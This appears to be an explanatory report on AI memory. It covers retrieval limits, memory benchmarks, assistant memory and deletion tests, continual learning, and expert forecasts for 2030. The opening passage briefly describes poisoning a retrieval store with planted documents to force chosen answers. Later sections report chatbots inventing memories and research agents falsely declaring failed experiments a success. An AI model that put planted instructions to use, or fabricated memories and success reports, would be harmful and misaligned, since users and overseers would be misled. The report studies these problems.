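Mohsin and colleagues describe problems that can arise even after the search. The retrieved text must fit within a limited number of tokens, and a system that fetches more notes to avoid missing a relevant one also fetches more irrelevant text. A single irrelevant passage can lower accuracy by up to 30%. Software that cuts documents into pieces may separate a rule from its exception. If a note contradicts what the model learned in training, the model may follow either, and a small change in wording or order can change which one it follows. Attackers can also plant documents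 in a store. In one experiment, five planted documents per question, in a collection of millions, produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Mohsin and colleagues regard these problems as fundamental limits that retrieval inherits from the model. However, the token limit applies to each call of the model, and a system can search again, read further or check a second source. The token limit is therefore mostly an engineering limit, although planted documents remain a serious risk for any store that outsiders can write to.

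### Theorems, costs and gaps in method

| Obstacle | Kind | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over an arbitrary history needs memory in proportion to its length | Theorem, for the hardest data | Repetition in real data; keeping the text and rereading parts of it |
| A fixed-size state can't keep unlimited detail | Theorem | A larger state, or a store outside the model |
| About 4.1 TB of cache per user and year | Cost | Shared heads, lower precision, cheaper hardware |
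| Models use only part of a long window | Gap in method | More long-range training, rescaled position codes, more selective attention |
| New training damages old knowledge | Gap in method, plus the cost of personal weights | Replay, protected directions, changes to the training algorithm |
| One short vector per note can't serve every large set of results | Theorem, if scores need a clear gap | Several vectors per note, word search, a model that reads the candidates |
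| Embedding networks fail on new questions | Gap in method, possibly a theorem for some tasks | The same alternatives |

### Does lasting memory need a new architecture?

The case for a new architecture starts from the fact that a transformer has no way to move information from a session into its weights, which stay fixed after training. The session is held in a cache that grows with every token. External notes and search can help, but they hold only what someone, or the model, thought to write down. An experienced accountant's sense that a lease looks odd may never be written down. If most valuable learning on the job is of this kind, better notes and search won't capture it, and a model needs a built-in way to turn experience into lasting changes. Haris and Onak's theorem gives this view some support, because it rules out the simple alternative of keeping everything in an ever longer context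 window while using little memory.

The theorems, however, make a weaker case for a new design than its supporters might hope. Any architecture with a fixed amount of memory has to discard detail, for the same counting reason as a state-space model. The remedies that have worked so far (Llama's shared heads, a different constant in the training algorithm, and more vectors per note) also fit existing models. Persistent memory does not depend on where the information is stored either, so Ms Aydin will get her reports in euros whether the rule is in the weights or in a file.

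The disagreement therefore depends on how much of what an assistant should learn can be put into words. Nearly all facts, preferences and instructions can be, and existing designs can reduce the obstacles, which are cost and poor search. It is less clear how much skill can be written down. The software agent that Cheng and colleagues tested gained only slightly from written instructions, even when it applied them to the right tasks. Even if text can't convey skill well enough, a new architecture may not be necessary. Regular retraining could teach the skill to an ordinary transformer, once someone finds a dependable way to stop each update from damaging what the last one taught.

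## How well do today's memory systems work?

Today's assistants can usually recall a single fact when someone asks for it directly. They do worse when the fact has changed since they recorded it, when a good answer needs it but nobody asks for it, and when a long task depends on many earlier details. Most systems that researchers have tested store memories as text outside the model. Methods that write new experience into the model's weights have so far been tested only in small experiments.

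### A move from Leeds to Bristol

Suppose a user moves from Leeds to Bristol in May, and in October asks an assistant for a nearby doctor. The system must have recorded the move, stored it in a searchable form and replaced the old address. It must then find the new address and use it in the reply. Each of these five steps can fail in a different way.

- *Recording.* The user may never announce the move, and only ask how to transfer a parking permit to Bristol. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, hid facts in test conversations in this way, and found that Coze, a commercial assistant, often failed to record them. Assistants also record things they shouldn't. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, gave five assistants text that contained phrases such as "remember", as a user might by pasting in an email. Copilot then stored about 21 more of a fictional user's 83 personal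 details than it did without such phrases. An email from a friend who has moved to York could leave the wrong city in the user's file.
- *Storing.* Most systems compress what they keep. Wu and colleagues found that cutting conversations down to separate facts lost information and lowered accuracy overall, though it helped with questions that drew on several sessions. Dates are easy to lose. Attaching them to stored facts, and using them to narrow the search, improved retrieval for questions about time by 7 to 11%.
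- *Updating.* *HaluMem* (2025), a test of memory systems, looks for old entries that the system changed wrongly, new information that it left out, and versions that contradict each other. A store that lists both Leeds and Bristol as the user's home has the last of these faults. Some systems let memories fade if nobody uses them, as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes, and reinforce those that come up often. Such a rule could favour Leeds, which the user mentioned every week, over Bristol, which came up once.
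- *Retrieving.* The request for a nearby doctor doesn't name a city. A search by meaning may rank an old chat about a doctor in Leeds above a note about removal vans and Bristol.
- *Using.* The right note may reach the context window, and the model may still reply with general advice on how to choose a doctor.

### What assistants keep and what they delete

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. It stores details that the user explicitly asked it to keep as saved memories, and it can also draw on past chats. OpenAI warns that it doesn't remember every detail of those chats and advises users to save anything it should always remember. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has picked out useful information from the chat history, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter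 Recall and Better Personalization*.

In June 2026, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of ChatGPT's memory that deals with the problem of the old address. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that it updates memories as time passes to keep them relevant. Users also get a summary page where they can correct or remove what ChatGPT has learned about them. Arora (2026) gives OpenAI's own test scores in *ChatGPT can now remember better*. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. The score for time-sensitive memory, the category closest to the house move example, rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The failure rate in that category fell by almost half, but the system still got about one in four cases wrong.

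Jarin and colleagues tested five assistants from the outside in June and July 2026. They invented two users, each with 83 personal attributes and unusual values that a model couldn't easily guess, and had them chat with each assistant. They then compared what the memory page displayed with what the assistant revealed when asked specific questions. Finally, they deleted everything and asked again. The attribute counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for ordinary chats. The leakage rates after deletion are averages over all their tests.

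| Assistant | Attributes on the visible memory page | Attributes that specific questions drew out | Leakage after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 59 | 17.8% |
| Replika | 32 | 40 | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 0 | 29 | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0 | 25 | 3.7% |
| Claude | 21 | 21 | 2.1% |

ChatGPT remembered the most about its users and Claude the least. The assistants that remembered more also leaked more after deletion, in the same order. Five products and two invented users are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense if systems with larger memories hold copies in more places. A Copilot or Gemini user who wanted to correct an old address would not have found it on the memory page.

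Deleting details from ChatGPT's memory is difficult. According to OpenAI's help pages, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT formed from it. To remove a detail, the user has to delete it from the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. The change can take time to spread through the system, which may account for some of the leakage that Jarin and colleagues measured. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

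*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) points out that most memory benchmarks check whether an agent gives the latest fact, but not whether the old one is gone from its memory. If a user moved from Leeds to Bristol, an assistant that recommended a doctor in Bristol would pass, even if the Leeds address were still in its memory and turned up on a delivery form a month later.

### The benchmarks of 2024

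Two benchmarks from 2024 still dominate the field. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of long conversations that average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, spread over as many as 32 sessions. Models at the time answered questions about these conversations much less well than people did, even with long context windows or RAG. An ordinary context window can now hold many whole LoCoMo conversations, and recent systems come close to the top score.

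LongMemEval is harder. Its 500 questions test whether an assistant can extract a fact, combine information from several sessions, reason about dates, notice that a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the user never mentioned the subject. Each question comes with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens, or 1.5 million in the longer version.

In August 2024, Wu and colleagues also tested commercial products on 97 of the questions, with much shorter histories of three to six sessions. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when given the whole history as text. ChatGPT, using the same model but relying on its own memory feature, answered 58% correctly, so the memory system accounted for the 34-point drop. Wu and colleagues observed that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on. Coze, also with GPT-4o, answered only 33% correctly. These products have changed a great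 deal since, so the scores are mainly useful as a historical baseline.

### Windows, summaries, indexes and files

*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven ways of storing the same histories, with the rest of the system fixed. The table shows the results for seven of them with Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model. A second language model judged the answers, and the scores are out of 100.

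| Storage method | LoCoMo score | Seconds per question | LongMemEval score | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word search | 49 | 2 | 50 | 7 |
| Vector search | 58 | 3 | 55 | 12 |
| Short summaries that point to full pages | 59 | 6 | 56 | 67 |
| Tree of summaries | 57 | 5 | 59 | 20 |
| Graph of people, things and relations | 68 | 29 | 63 | 194 |
| Whole history in the context window | 67 | 16 | 19 | 23 |
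| Extra weights trained on the history | 40 | 5 | 29 | 172 |

Placing the whole history in the context window scores nearly as high as the best method on LoCoMo, but lowest of these seven methods on LongMemEval, whose histories are about seven times as long. The graph method scores highest on both tests, but takes more than three minutes per question on LongMemEval. Word search takes seven seconds there and scores 13 points lower. The graph may be worth the wait for a lawyer who asks two questions a day, but a chatbot that slow would lose its users.

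The ranking of memory methods changes again when an agent has to act. With the same model, short strategies distilled from past attempts did best on simulated household tasks, and plain word search did best on coding. Retrieving more notes helped with questions about conversations but hurt performance on the household tasks. When Huang and colleagues measured the model's attention, they found that more of it moved away from the current situation as the system retrieved more text. This likely explains the drop, because an agent has to attend to its current situation to act. They conclude that developers should choose the storage method to suit the task.

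A running summary uses the fewest tokens of any memory system and keeps the least information. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) ran a diary chatbot for four months with 40 users and seven versions of its memory. Given only a summary of earlier conversations, the underlying model answered 20% of the questions in existing benchmarks. When the context window also included every earlier turn, it answered 70%, but each session used 22 times as many input tokens.

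Storing notes in files worked best in the largest of these tests, *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Its 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know about a customised website, such as which steps a refund takes or which button causes trouble. They come with records of up to 500 earlier tasks, or about 115 million tokens. Without those records, the best model answered only 14% of the questions correctly. The test then compared systems that had to find the evidence in the records and pass it to the same model, which wrote the answer.

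The strongest existing RAG system reached 48.5%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 69.3% with the records stored as plain files that it could open and search. A coding agent with added instructions and helper scripts reached 72.5%. An agent that works with files can check what it has found and search again if something is missing, while simpler RAG systems retrieve only once. The extra searching takes time. Codex took about 182 seconds per question, compared with about 26 seconds for a RAG system that the researchers designed, which reached 57.8%.

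### Where context rot appears

Context rot depends heavily on what the model has to find. If a question repeats the words of the relevant passage, a model can match them even in a very long text. NoLiMa, a test from 2025, used questions that don't repeat those words. For example, to answer which character had been to Dresden, a model had to find the one who lives next to the city's opera house. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models tested scored less than half as well as they did on short texts.

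*Locomo-Plus* (2026) found a similar split in conversations. It tested 100 cases of each of three kinds of memory while lengthening the dialogue step by step. Recall of a single, clearly located fact held up, but recall of events scattered over the dialogue declined steadily. Performance fell most steeply on what the paper calls cognitive memory, where an earlier remark should constrain a later answer even though no question refers to it. The request for a doctor is an example, since the user asks about doctors and the relevant remark was about a house move.

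Other measurements separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the question. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87% of LongMemEval's questions correctly when given only the sessions that contained the evidence, and 61% when given the full 115,000 tokens. Two years later, *LongMemEval-V2* reported a similar check on GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 86% with only the relevant moments and a few summary notes, and 65% with complete records of the relevant tasks. Context rot explains only part of that gap, because some of the complete records were too long for the window and the notes also helped. On questions about recurring traps in the website, the model scored just under 50% either way, which suggests that it had trouble interpreting the evidence even after the researchers had located it.

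There is stronger evidence that context rot exists than that it affects current models. None of these tests covers the flagship models of autumn 2026. The results from small open models, such as the fall from 67 to 19 in the comparison of storage methods, probably exaggerate the decline a user of a leading assistant would see. In that comparison, the longer histories also came with different questions.

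### Tasks that run over many sessions

Recalling a fact is only useful if it changes what the agent does next. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 701 tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. For instance, an agent buys a camera body and in a later session must choose a lens that fits it. In other tasks, the agent adds travellers to a group trip one by one, narrows a web search condition by condition, or builds a proof from its lemmas. A task has about seven linked parts and takes 57 actions on average.

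The systems completed between 9% and 20% of tasks, averaged across task types. The kind of memory made surprisingly little difference. Success rates were 9 to 19% with long context windows, 12 to 14% with dedicated memory systems, and 17 to 20% with RAG. No system completed any of the group travel tasks, although the best one met 62% of the individual constraints. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of the purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the six-item bundles. If every purchase had the same independent chance of success, 24% of the bundles would have been correct. The rate would be lower if later purchases, which depend on more earlier ones, fail more often. He et al. did find that success declined with each further step, for every method.

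External memory helped on the tasks with the longest records. Web search tasks produced about 122,000 tokens each. A small GPT-5 model completed 6% of them with the full record in its context window and 28% when it could look up earlier sessions by keyword search. With the same keyword search, it completed none of the shorter shopping tasks. All the external memory systems were also slower, taking 90 to 133 seconds per part of a task, compared with 74 for the same model with a long context window.

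*MemoryArena* doesn't test memory alone. A group itinerary with 30 slots and chains of preferences is hard to plan even with perfect notes, and He and colleagues report failures to use information as well as failures to remember it. Their main results come from small models and models from late 2025. Still, the benchmark shows that a near-perfect score on LoCoMo is weak evidence that an agent can finish connected work.

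*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that AI agents lost track of earlier decisions and settings over long tasks in four attempts at autonomous research. The researchers had six agents, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, try to turn four machine-learning ideas into finished papers. Three of the ideas failed, and a conference for research by AI systems accepted the paper from the fourth. The agents ran baseline experiments with different settings from those in their own plans, which can invalidate the comparison. When one agent wrote up the results, it never opened the early files that explained the purpose of the work, so the draft read like a list of experiments without a motive.

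All that information was in files the agents could have read. The remedy was a prompt that made Claude Code record its decisions and outputs at the end of every session. The researchers observed these failures but didn't count them. They also describe five other causes of trouble, including a habit of declaring success when an experiment had plainly failed, so the case doesn't show how many projects better memory would have saved.

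Memory systems still handle changing facts poorly in 2026 tests. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations lasting weeks to months and deducted points whenever an answer relied on information that was no longer valid. The four models and six memory agents tested often reused such information, and the memory agents did only marginally better than the plain models. OpenAI's scores for time-sensitive memory suggest more progress, but OpenAI chose the test and ran it on its own product.

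Most benchmarks also test a memory system at a single point in time. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) notes that over a year, a developer may replace the model, move the stored notes to another system or clear some of them. A new model might interpret an old note differently from the model that wrote it, so a system could pass a test in January and fail it in June even if nobody has changed the notes.

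### Facts the assistant knows but doesn't mention

Sumida and colleagues collected rare evidence from real users of a diary chatbot. They found 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation, such as "the music Luke recommended" (Luke was the chatbot). They then tested the underlying model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the entire history in its context window. When asked directly, it answered 78.8% of questions about the earlier conversation, but it mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts in its natural replies.

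That 71-point gap overstates the failure, because a good reply needn't list every musician the chatbot once recommended. A fairer measure is whether the reply showed any memory of the topic, which it did in 22% of cases. Given only a summary, GPT-4.1-mini scored 24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 33% and GPT-5.5 53%. A stronger model thus helped far more than a longer history did. Two dedicated memory systems, Mem0 and Letta, also helped far more, raising GPT-4.1-mini's score to about 57 or 58%.

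The weak step was the last one in the cycle, where the model uses the details in its reply. In another trial, the software extracted the relevant details and gave them to the model as notes. In 37 of the 48 cases where the notes contained the right details, the reply left them out.

Users did not seem to value a larger memory for its own sake. Their average ratings were almost the same for all seven versions, including the one with only a summary. One reason may be that users or the chatbot explicitly brought up the past in just 3.5% of sessions. When users did bring it up, they rated the session higher if the reply showed that the chatbot remembered. That finding rests on 48 sessions from 16 people and is barely statistically significant. It is also easier to excuse a diary companion for forgetting than an accountant's assistant that forgets an instruction.

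### When a memory failure becomes a hallucination

A system that lacks a memory can either report that it is missing or make one up. GPT-4.1-mini behaved as follows in the 72 replies from the version with the full history.

| Reply | Number out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Generic, with no sign of memory | 28 |
| Recalled only the gist | 19 |
| Invented details of the earlier conversation | 17 |
| Made full use of the earlier details | 6 |
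| Admitted that it didn't remember | 2 |

The model invented a memory more than eight times as often as it said it had none, although the true details were in its context window. It also made the opposite error when one user asked whether it remembered what they had said about Brittany, and it replied that they had never discussed the subject. Both errors are false statements about the source, and a user who doesn't remember the earlier conversation exactly can't easily notice them.

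*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) distinguishes two ways a faulty store produces falsehoods. The agent may retrieve entries that are irrelevant or don't exist, or it may have wrongly changed or deleted entries earlier. In both cases it relies on its memory without checking it. Such errors are hard to catch. In the example of the doctor in Leeds, if the store still lists the old address, a recommendation for Leeds matches the text in the context window. A reviewer that compares the answer with its source would therefore approve it, and a probe for uncertainty might find none.

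An ordinary hallucination ends with the session unless someone acts on it, but if a memory system records a detail the assistant invented, later sessions will receive it as a fact about the user. Keeping the date and original wording with each entry would let software trace such errors. It would also let the assistant ask whether the user still lives in Leeds before recommending a doctor, a form of abstention that requires only a short reply from the user.

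### Writing experience into the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning works poorly as memory. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, training extra weights on the conversation history was among the weakest methods on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval. The researchers suggest that facts stored this way are hard to inspect and to query selectively. For example, nobody can search a set of weights for the user's address as they could search written notes.

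Several newer methods try to make such learning more precise. Titans, a design from Google, adds a small memory network whose weights change while the model reads. Unexpected text causes larger changes, and older content gradually decays. Nested Learning, also from Google, extends the idea to a whole model whose parts update at different speeds. The fast parts follow the current text, and the slow ones are meant to hold lasting knowledge. In self-generated fine-tuning, the model rewrites a new document as training examples, such as a list of its implications, and is then trained on them. The original experiments with these methods used models with fewer than ten billion weights. They mainly tested language modelling, retrieval from long texts and questions about short passages, which are very different from a year of work for one client.

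Sparse memory fine-tuning addresses forgetting most directly. It uses a model with memory layers, which contain a large table of slots, and any piece of text activates only a few of them. For each batch of new facts, the method ranks the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that favors slots the new text uses often and other text seldom uses. Training then changes only the highest-ranked slots. In the toy network with two weights, this would be like having a spare weight that the old question doesn't use.

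*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tested the method on factual questions. The model lost 11% of its earlier performance as it learned new facts, compared with 89% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning is an easy baseline to beat because it does nothing to protect old facts, and replay would be a harder baseline. The paper acknowledges that RAG is the natural way to handle facts at present. Its longer-term aim is a model that keeps improving at many kinds of task.

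The original method requires memory layers, which most existing models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these layers to models after pre-training. On two sets of factual questions, the modified models adapted quickly and forgot little. Full fine-tuning learned less and severely damaged performance on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The paper also tests a different way of choosing slots, which preserved more old knowledge when the new material gave only a weak training signal. How much the models learned and retained still depended on the task.

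No major assistant is known to use a comparable method. OpenAI's help pages describe ChatGPT's memory as saved entries, summaries, past chats and files, which a user can, at least in principle, delete one by one. Jarin and colleagues note that companies don't publish how their memory features work, so outsiders can't rule out that these features involve some training on user data. Personal weights would make deletion harder still, because an engineer can erase the Leeds address from a file, but no one has a reliable way to erase it from a network that has learned it.

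## What do surveys and prediction markets expect by 2030?

The most detailed forecast of how serious hallucination and weak memory will be in 2030 comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In late summer 2025, its median expert expected 20% of the panel to call a lack of long-term memory a serious limitation at the end of 2030, and 35% to say the same of hallucination. The experts were forecasting their colleagues' votes, not the chance that each problem will persist.

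### Who answered, and what

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts about AI. Its 339 experts come from computer science, industry, economics and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

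The list of limitations came from the first wave of the survey, in which experts wrote in their own words what held AI back in 2025 and what experts would still name by 2030. A team member explained under the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, that the most common answers became the list for the next wave. The instructions gave hallucination, short task horizons and limited metacognition as examples, which may have helped hallucination and metacognition onto the list. Memory was not among the examples, so the experts raised it unprompted.

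LEAP's second survey (*Wave 2*, 2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between August 18 and September 15, 2025. Fewer than a quarter of the experts (63) were computer scientists. The others were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. This mix may matter less than it seems, because only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert across the first three waves showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce.

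For each of seven limitations, respondents forecast what percentage of the expert panel would agree at the end of 2030 that it was serious. The institute plans to ask the panelists in January 2031, and each will choose "Agree" or "Disagree". If the panel's membership has changed a lot by then, the institute will reweight the answers or recruit a similar panel. This may well be necessary because the monthly surveys are due to run only through 2028.

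| Limitation | Median expert's forecast of the share who will agree | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Limited collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Limited ability to generalise | 50% | 25–60% |
| Weakness in dealing with the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Limited metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |

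Experts disagreed much more about hallucination than about memory. A quarter expected 60% or more of the panel to call hallucination serious, and another quarter expected 20% or less. For memory, three quarters of experts expected 40% or less.

The public's medians all fell between 25% and 35%, so the public was more pessimistic than experts about memory and far more optimistic about metacognition. The narrow range may mean that many people had no firm view on how the limitations differ.

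The ranges in the table show how much the experts disagreed with each other, since each expert gave a single number per limitation. On other questions, the institute also asked how sure the experts were of their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that this uncertainty made up about half of the total variation. The table doesn't show whether an expert who answered 20% for memory thought 10% or 40% was nearly as likely.

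### A share of votes is not a probability

The institute confused the two when it first reported another LEAP question, which described three scenarios for 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult problems. In the "rapid" one, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, and it finishes years of research in days, weeks or months. Respondents forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the working paper of November 2025 presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

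Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that a forecast of Joe Biden winning 55% of the vote doesn't give the probability that he will win the election, which might be 70% or 90%. A co-author of the LEAP paper replied that the results could still represent the probability that a scenario would match reality best. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, the institute changed its text after further discussion. The new text has the average expert expecting 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Copies of the paper with the old sentence in the executive summary are still online.

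To show how far the numbers can drift apart, titotal imagines an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. This expert also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress had been rapid, and with 20% probability if it had not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%,

which is well above the expert's own 23%. The share of panelists who choose it is a different quantity again, because a majority can be narrow or overwhelming. titotal suspects that many respondents answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was, and one superforecaster admitted having done so.

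The institute asked about votes because they can be counted, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether "rapid progress" happened. Ezra Karger, a senior author on the working paper, added that the method separates a stubborn expert's own view from their forecast of what colleagues will conclude. He also argued that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions, and titotal accepts this point.

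The question about limitations has the same form, although titotal found the other questions of this kind less confusing at a glance. Some experts clearly understood it. One predicted that "only a minority" would still call hallucinations serious, and another expected metacognition to attract "the highest agreement among panelists". The form also suits this subject better than some others, because whether hallucination is serious is a matter of degree and the panel could easily be divided. By contrast, Bouchard points out that if someone asked what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted, the only sensible answers would be close to 0% or 100%.

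Experts who understood the question perfectly could still have given the same answer while holding very different beliefs. The three hypothetical experts below would all expect an average share of about 35% for hallucination.

| What the expert believes about the vote | Expected share | Chance that most of the panel calls hallucination serious |
|---|---|---|
| 35% will agree, for certain | 35% | 0% |
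| 30% chance that 80% agree; otherwise 15% agree | 34.5% | 30% |
| 45% chance that 60% agree; otherwise 15% agree | 35.25% | 45% |

The table treats each forecast as an average over possible outcomes, but the institute describes the answers as 50th-percentile forecasts, meaning the true share is equally likely to be above or below the number given. An expert with either of the last two sets of beliefs should then have answered 15% rather than 35%. We don't know how many respondents considered this distinction. Taken literally, an answer below 50% means the expert thought a majority vote had at most an even chance. The median expert therefore thought it no more likely than not that most of the panel would call hallucination serious, and thought the same about memory.

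These numbers don't show whether an expert personally expects hallucination to be serious. An expert convinced that it will be serious might still answer 20% because they think their colleagues are too easily impressed. titotal recommends asking experts for both their own belief and their forecast of the panel's vote.

### How much trouble is "serious"?

LEAP counts a limitation as "serious" if it still limits what the best systems are worth or can achieve, so the votes could move in a different direction from the error rate. If companies learn to check the output cheaply, hallucination may stop being serious even if models make as many errors as before. It could also become more serious without any change in the error rate, for example if a client who has used an assistant for first drafts wants it to file tax returns without supervision.

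The definition also sets no threshold. If errors consume a fifth of the labour that an AI service saves, the service may still be well worth running. In that case, a panelist who reads the definition strictly would have to agree that hallucination constrains economic value, while one who uses the everyday sense of "serious" would probably disagree. The question allows only two answers, so neither panelist could explain their reading.

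Differences in how the limitations were worded may also explain part of the gap between 20% and 35%. The memory item describes systems that "cannot retain and utilize information across sessions or long interactions". An assistant that remembers a client's preference for euros already retains and uses information to some extent, however often it fails. The hallucination item describes systems that "give plausible-sounding but incorrect or fabricated information", which remains true of a system that does so once in a thousand answers. A panelist who read both descriptions literally in 2031 would therefore find it easier to conclude that the memory description no longer applied.

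Nobody has measured the size of that effect, but wording greatly changed the answers in at least one earlier survey by the institute. Bouchard recalls that in 2023 it asked people for the odds of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events. The second estimate is 750,000 times smaller than the first. A LEAP author considers this mainly a problem with very low probabilities, so percentages such as 20 and 35 should be less affected by wording. The institute is also testing wording within LEAP.

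The question is about state-of-the-art systems, so it also covers the search tools, databases and notes that developers attach to a model. Experts could therefore give low forecasts without believing that a model alone would stop making up facts such as birthdays.

### Memory without learning

The low forecast for memory covers only persistent memory. LEAP puts continual learning in a separate item with metacognition, a system's ability to assess and regulate its own thinking. That item includes not noticing one's own errors, not knowing when to ask for help, and not acquiring new capabilities after training. Its median of 55% is the highest of the seven items.

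The accountant's assistant could have problems that fall under either item. If it forgets by December that Ms Aydin wants her reports in euros, it has the kind of memory problem that the median expert expects only 20% of the panel to find serious. If it remembers every instruction but still misreads leases after the accountant has corrected it all year, its problem falls under the item with 55%. That item, rather than the one with 20%, is the relevant forecast of whether AI will soon learn on the job.

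The 55% also can't be read as a forecast for continual learning alone. An item with several parts can attract more agreement than any single part would, because panelists may agree to all of it when they think only one part is serious. The published comments on this item also focus more on metacognition. One expert calls it "the number one limitation today" and expects that to remain so by 2030. Another thinks that continual learning may improve while systems still struggle to find and acquire new skills on their own. Someone who expected continual learning to be solved by 2030 could consistently have forecast 55% for the combined item.

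This item also overlaps with hallucination, because a model that knows when to defer can abstain instead of guessing, as GPT-5-thinking-mini often did. If the panel expects models to remain poor at knowing what they don't know, its lower figure for hallucination may instead reflect trust in checks from outside the model. In their written reasons, the experts with low forecasts mostly relied on such checks.

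### The experts' reasons

The broadest disagreement was about whether scaling up current models would be enough. Experts with low forecasts tended to think that more computing power, larger models and more data would improve memory and reasoning as they had improved other abilities. Those with high forecasts often considered the limitations "intrinsically interlinked" and called for new architectures.

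Many of the optimists about hallucination noted that false statements had already become much less common. They expected products to combine retrieval with tools and verifiers, which are programs or models that check an answer before the user sees it. One expert also listed constrained decoding, in which software blocks output that breaks a set rule, and answers that include a statement of uncertainty. Some expected users to learn to write better prompts. Better prompts would make hallucination less of a problem in practice even if the models stayed the same, and so could lower the vote.

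Several experts with high forecasts accepted that retrieval and tools would help, but thought hallucination would still hold back high-stakes work such as medicine and law. The two sides can agree on the error rate and still answer the survey differently. Results since the survey partly support both sides. The best scores on AA-Omniscience have risen steeply, but a lawyer would still have to check every memo.

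Murphy and colleagues found that experts largely agreed the memory problem is solvable but disagreed, mainly about how soon and how completely it would be solved. Optimists pointed to rapid progress in vector databases, which store notes for search by meaning, and in agents that carry their state from one session to the next. Pessimists cited context rot and the limits of RAG, and one doubted that an AI could work continuously for years as a human expert does.

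The optimists' examples address storing and finding information. In later tests, systems have often been worse at updating and using it. The diary chatbot that Sumida and colleagues tested usually left out relevant details even when its notes contained them. A stronger model did much better when given only a summary, which supports the view that better models will use their memories better without a new design.

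One expert expected many memory limits to shift from technical ones, where "it can't be done", to engineering ones, where the solution is "expensive, brittle, or not universally applied". The theorems and costs behind today's memory systems fit this description well. But that shift alone would not produce a vote as low as 20%. A memory that takes three minutes to answer a question, or fails after an update, can limit a product's economic value as much as having no memory. For the median forecast to come true, memory must also become inexpensive, fast and dependable enough that most panelists no longer notice its drawbacks.

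Commercial effort is another reason for optimism, though experts stated it most clearly when writing about other items on the list. One, writing about reasoning, was struck by how much models improve "when an entire industry focuses" on a skill. Another expected that strong commercial incentives would produce common standards for cooperation between AI systems. Customers also want assistants that remember them and don't invent facts. But as long as most benchmarks reward guessing, a company competing for the top of a leaderboard has a reason to train a model that guesses.

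The optimists have a harder time answering the argument that the limitations are linked. If a model can't recognise its own mistakes, an outside checker has to catch them all, and checkers work best on claims they can look up or test. It is much harder to verify that a diagnosis follows from a patient's symptoms. The pessimists may therefore be right about medicine even if search eliminates nearly all errors on short factual questions. But the argument doesn't support their conclusion that only a new architecture will work, since better training could also teach an existing model to recognise its mistakes.

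LEAP attributes these reasons to "many", "several" or "some" respondents without giving counts, so readers cannot tell how common each one was. The institute also offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful and informative rationales, which rewards good arguments more than typical ones.

### No sign of an update

The panel made its forecasts more than a year ago, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 and before any of the AA-Omniscience results or the 2026 memory benchmarks. Given the test results since then, experts might now worry less about hallucination and more about memory. A second round would show whether they do.

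No later wave appears to have repeated the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on Wave 4, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covers AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure. Wave 8 was the first to return to a question from Wave 1, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That wave covered AI's overall impact on society, timelines for general AI and progress on long tasks, but the post doesn't list the limitations among its topics.

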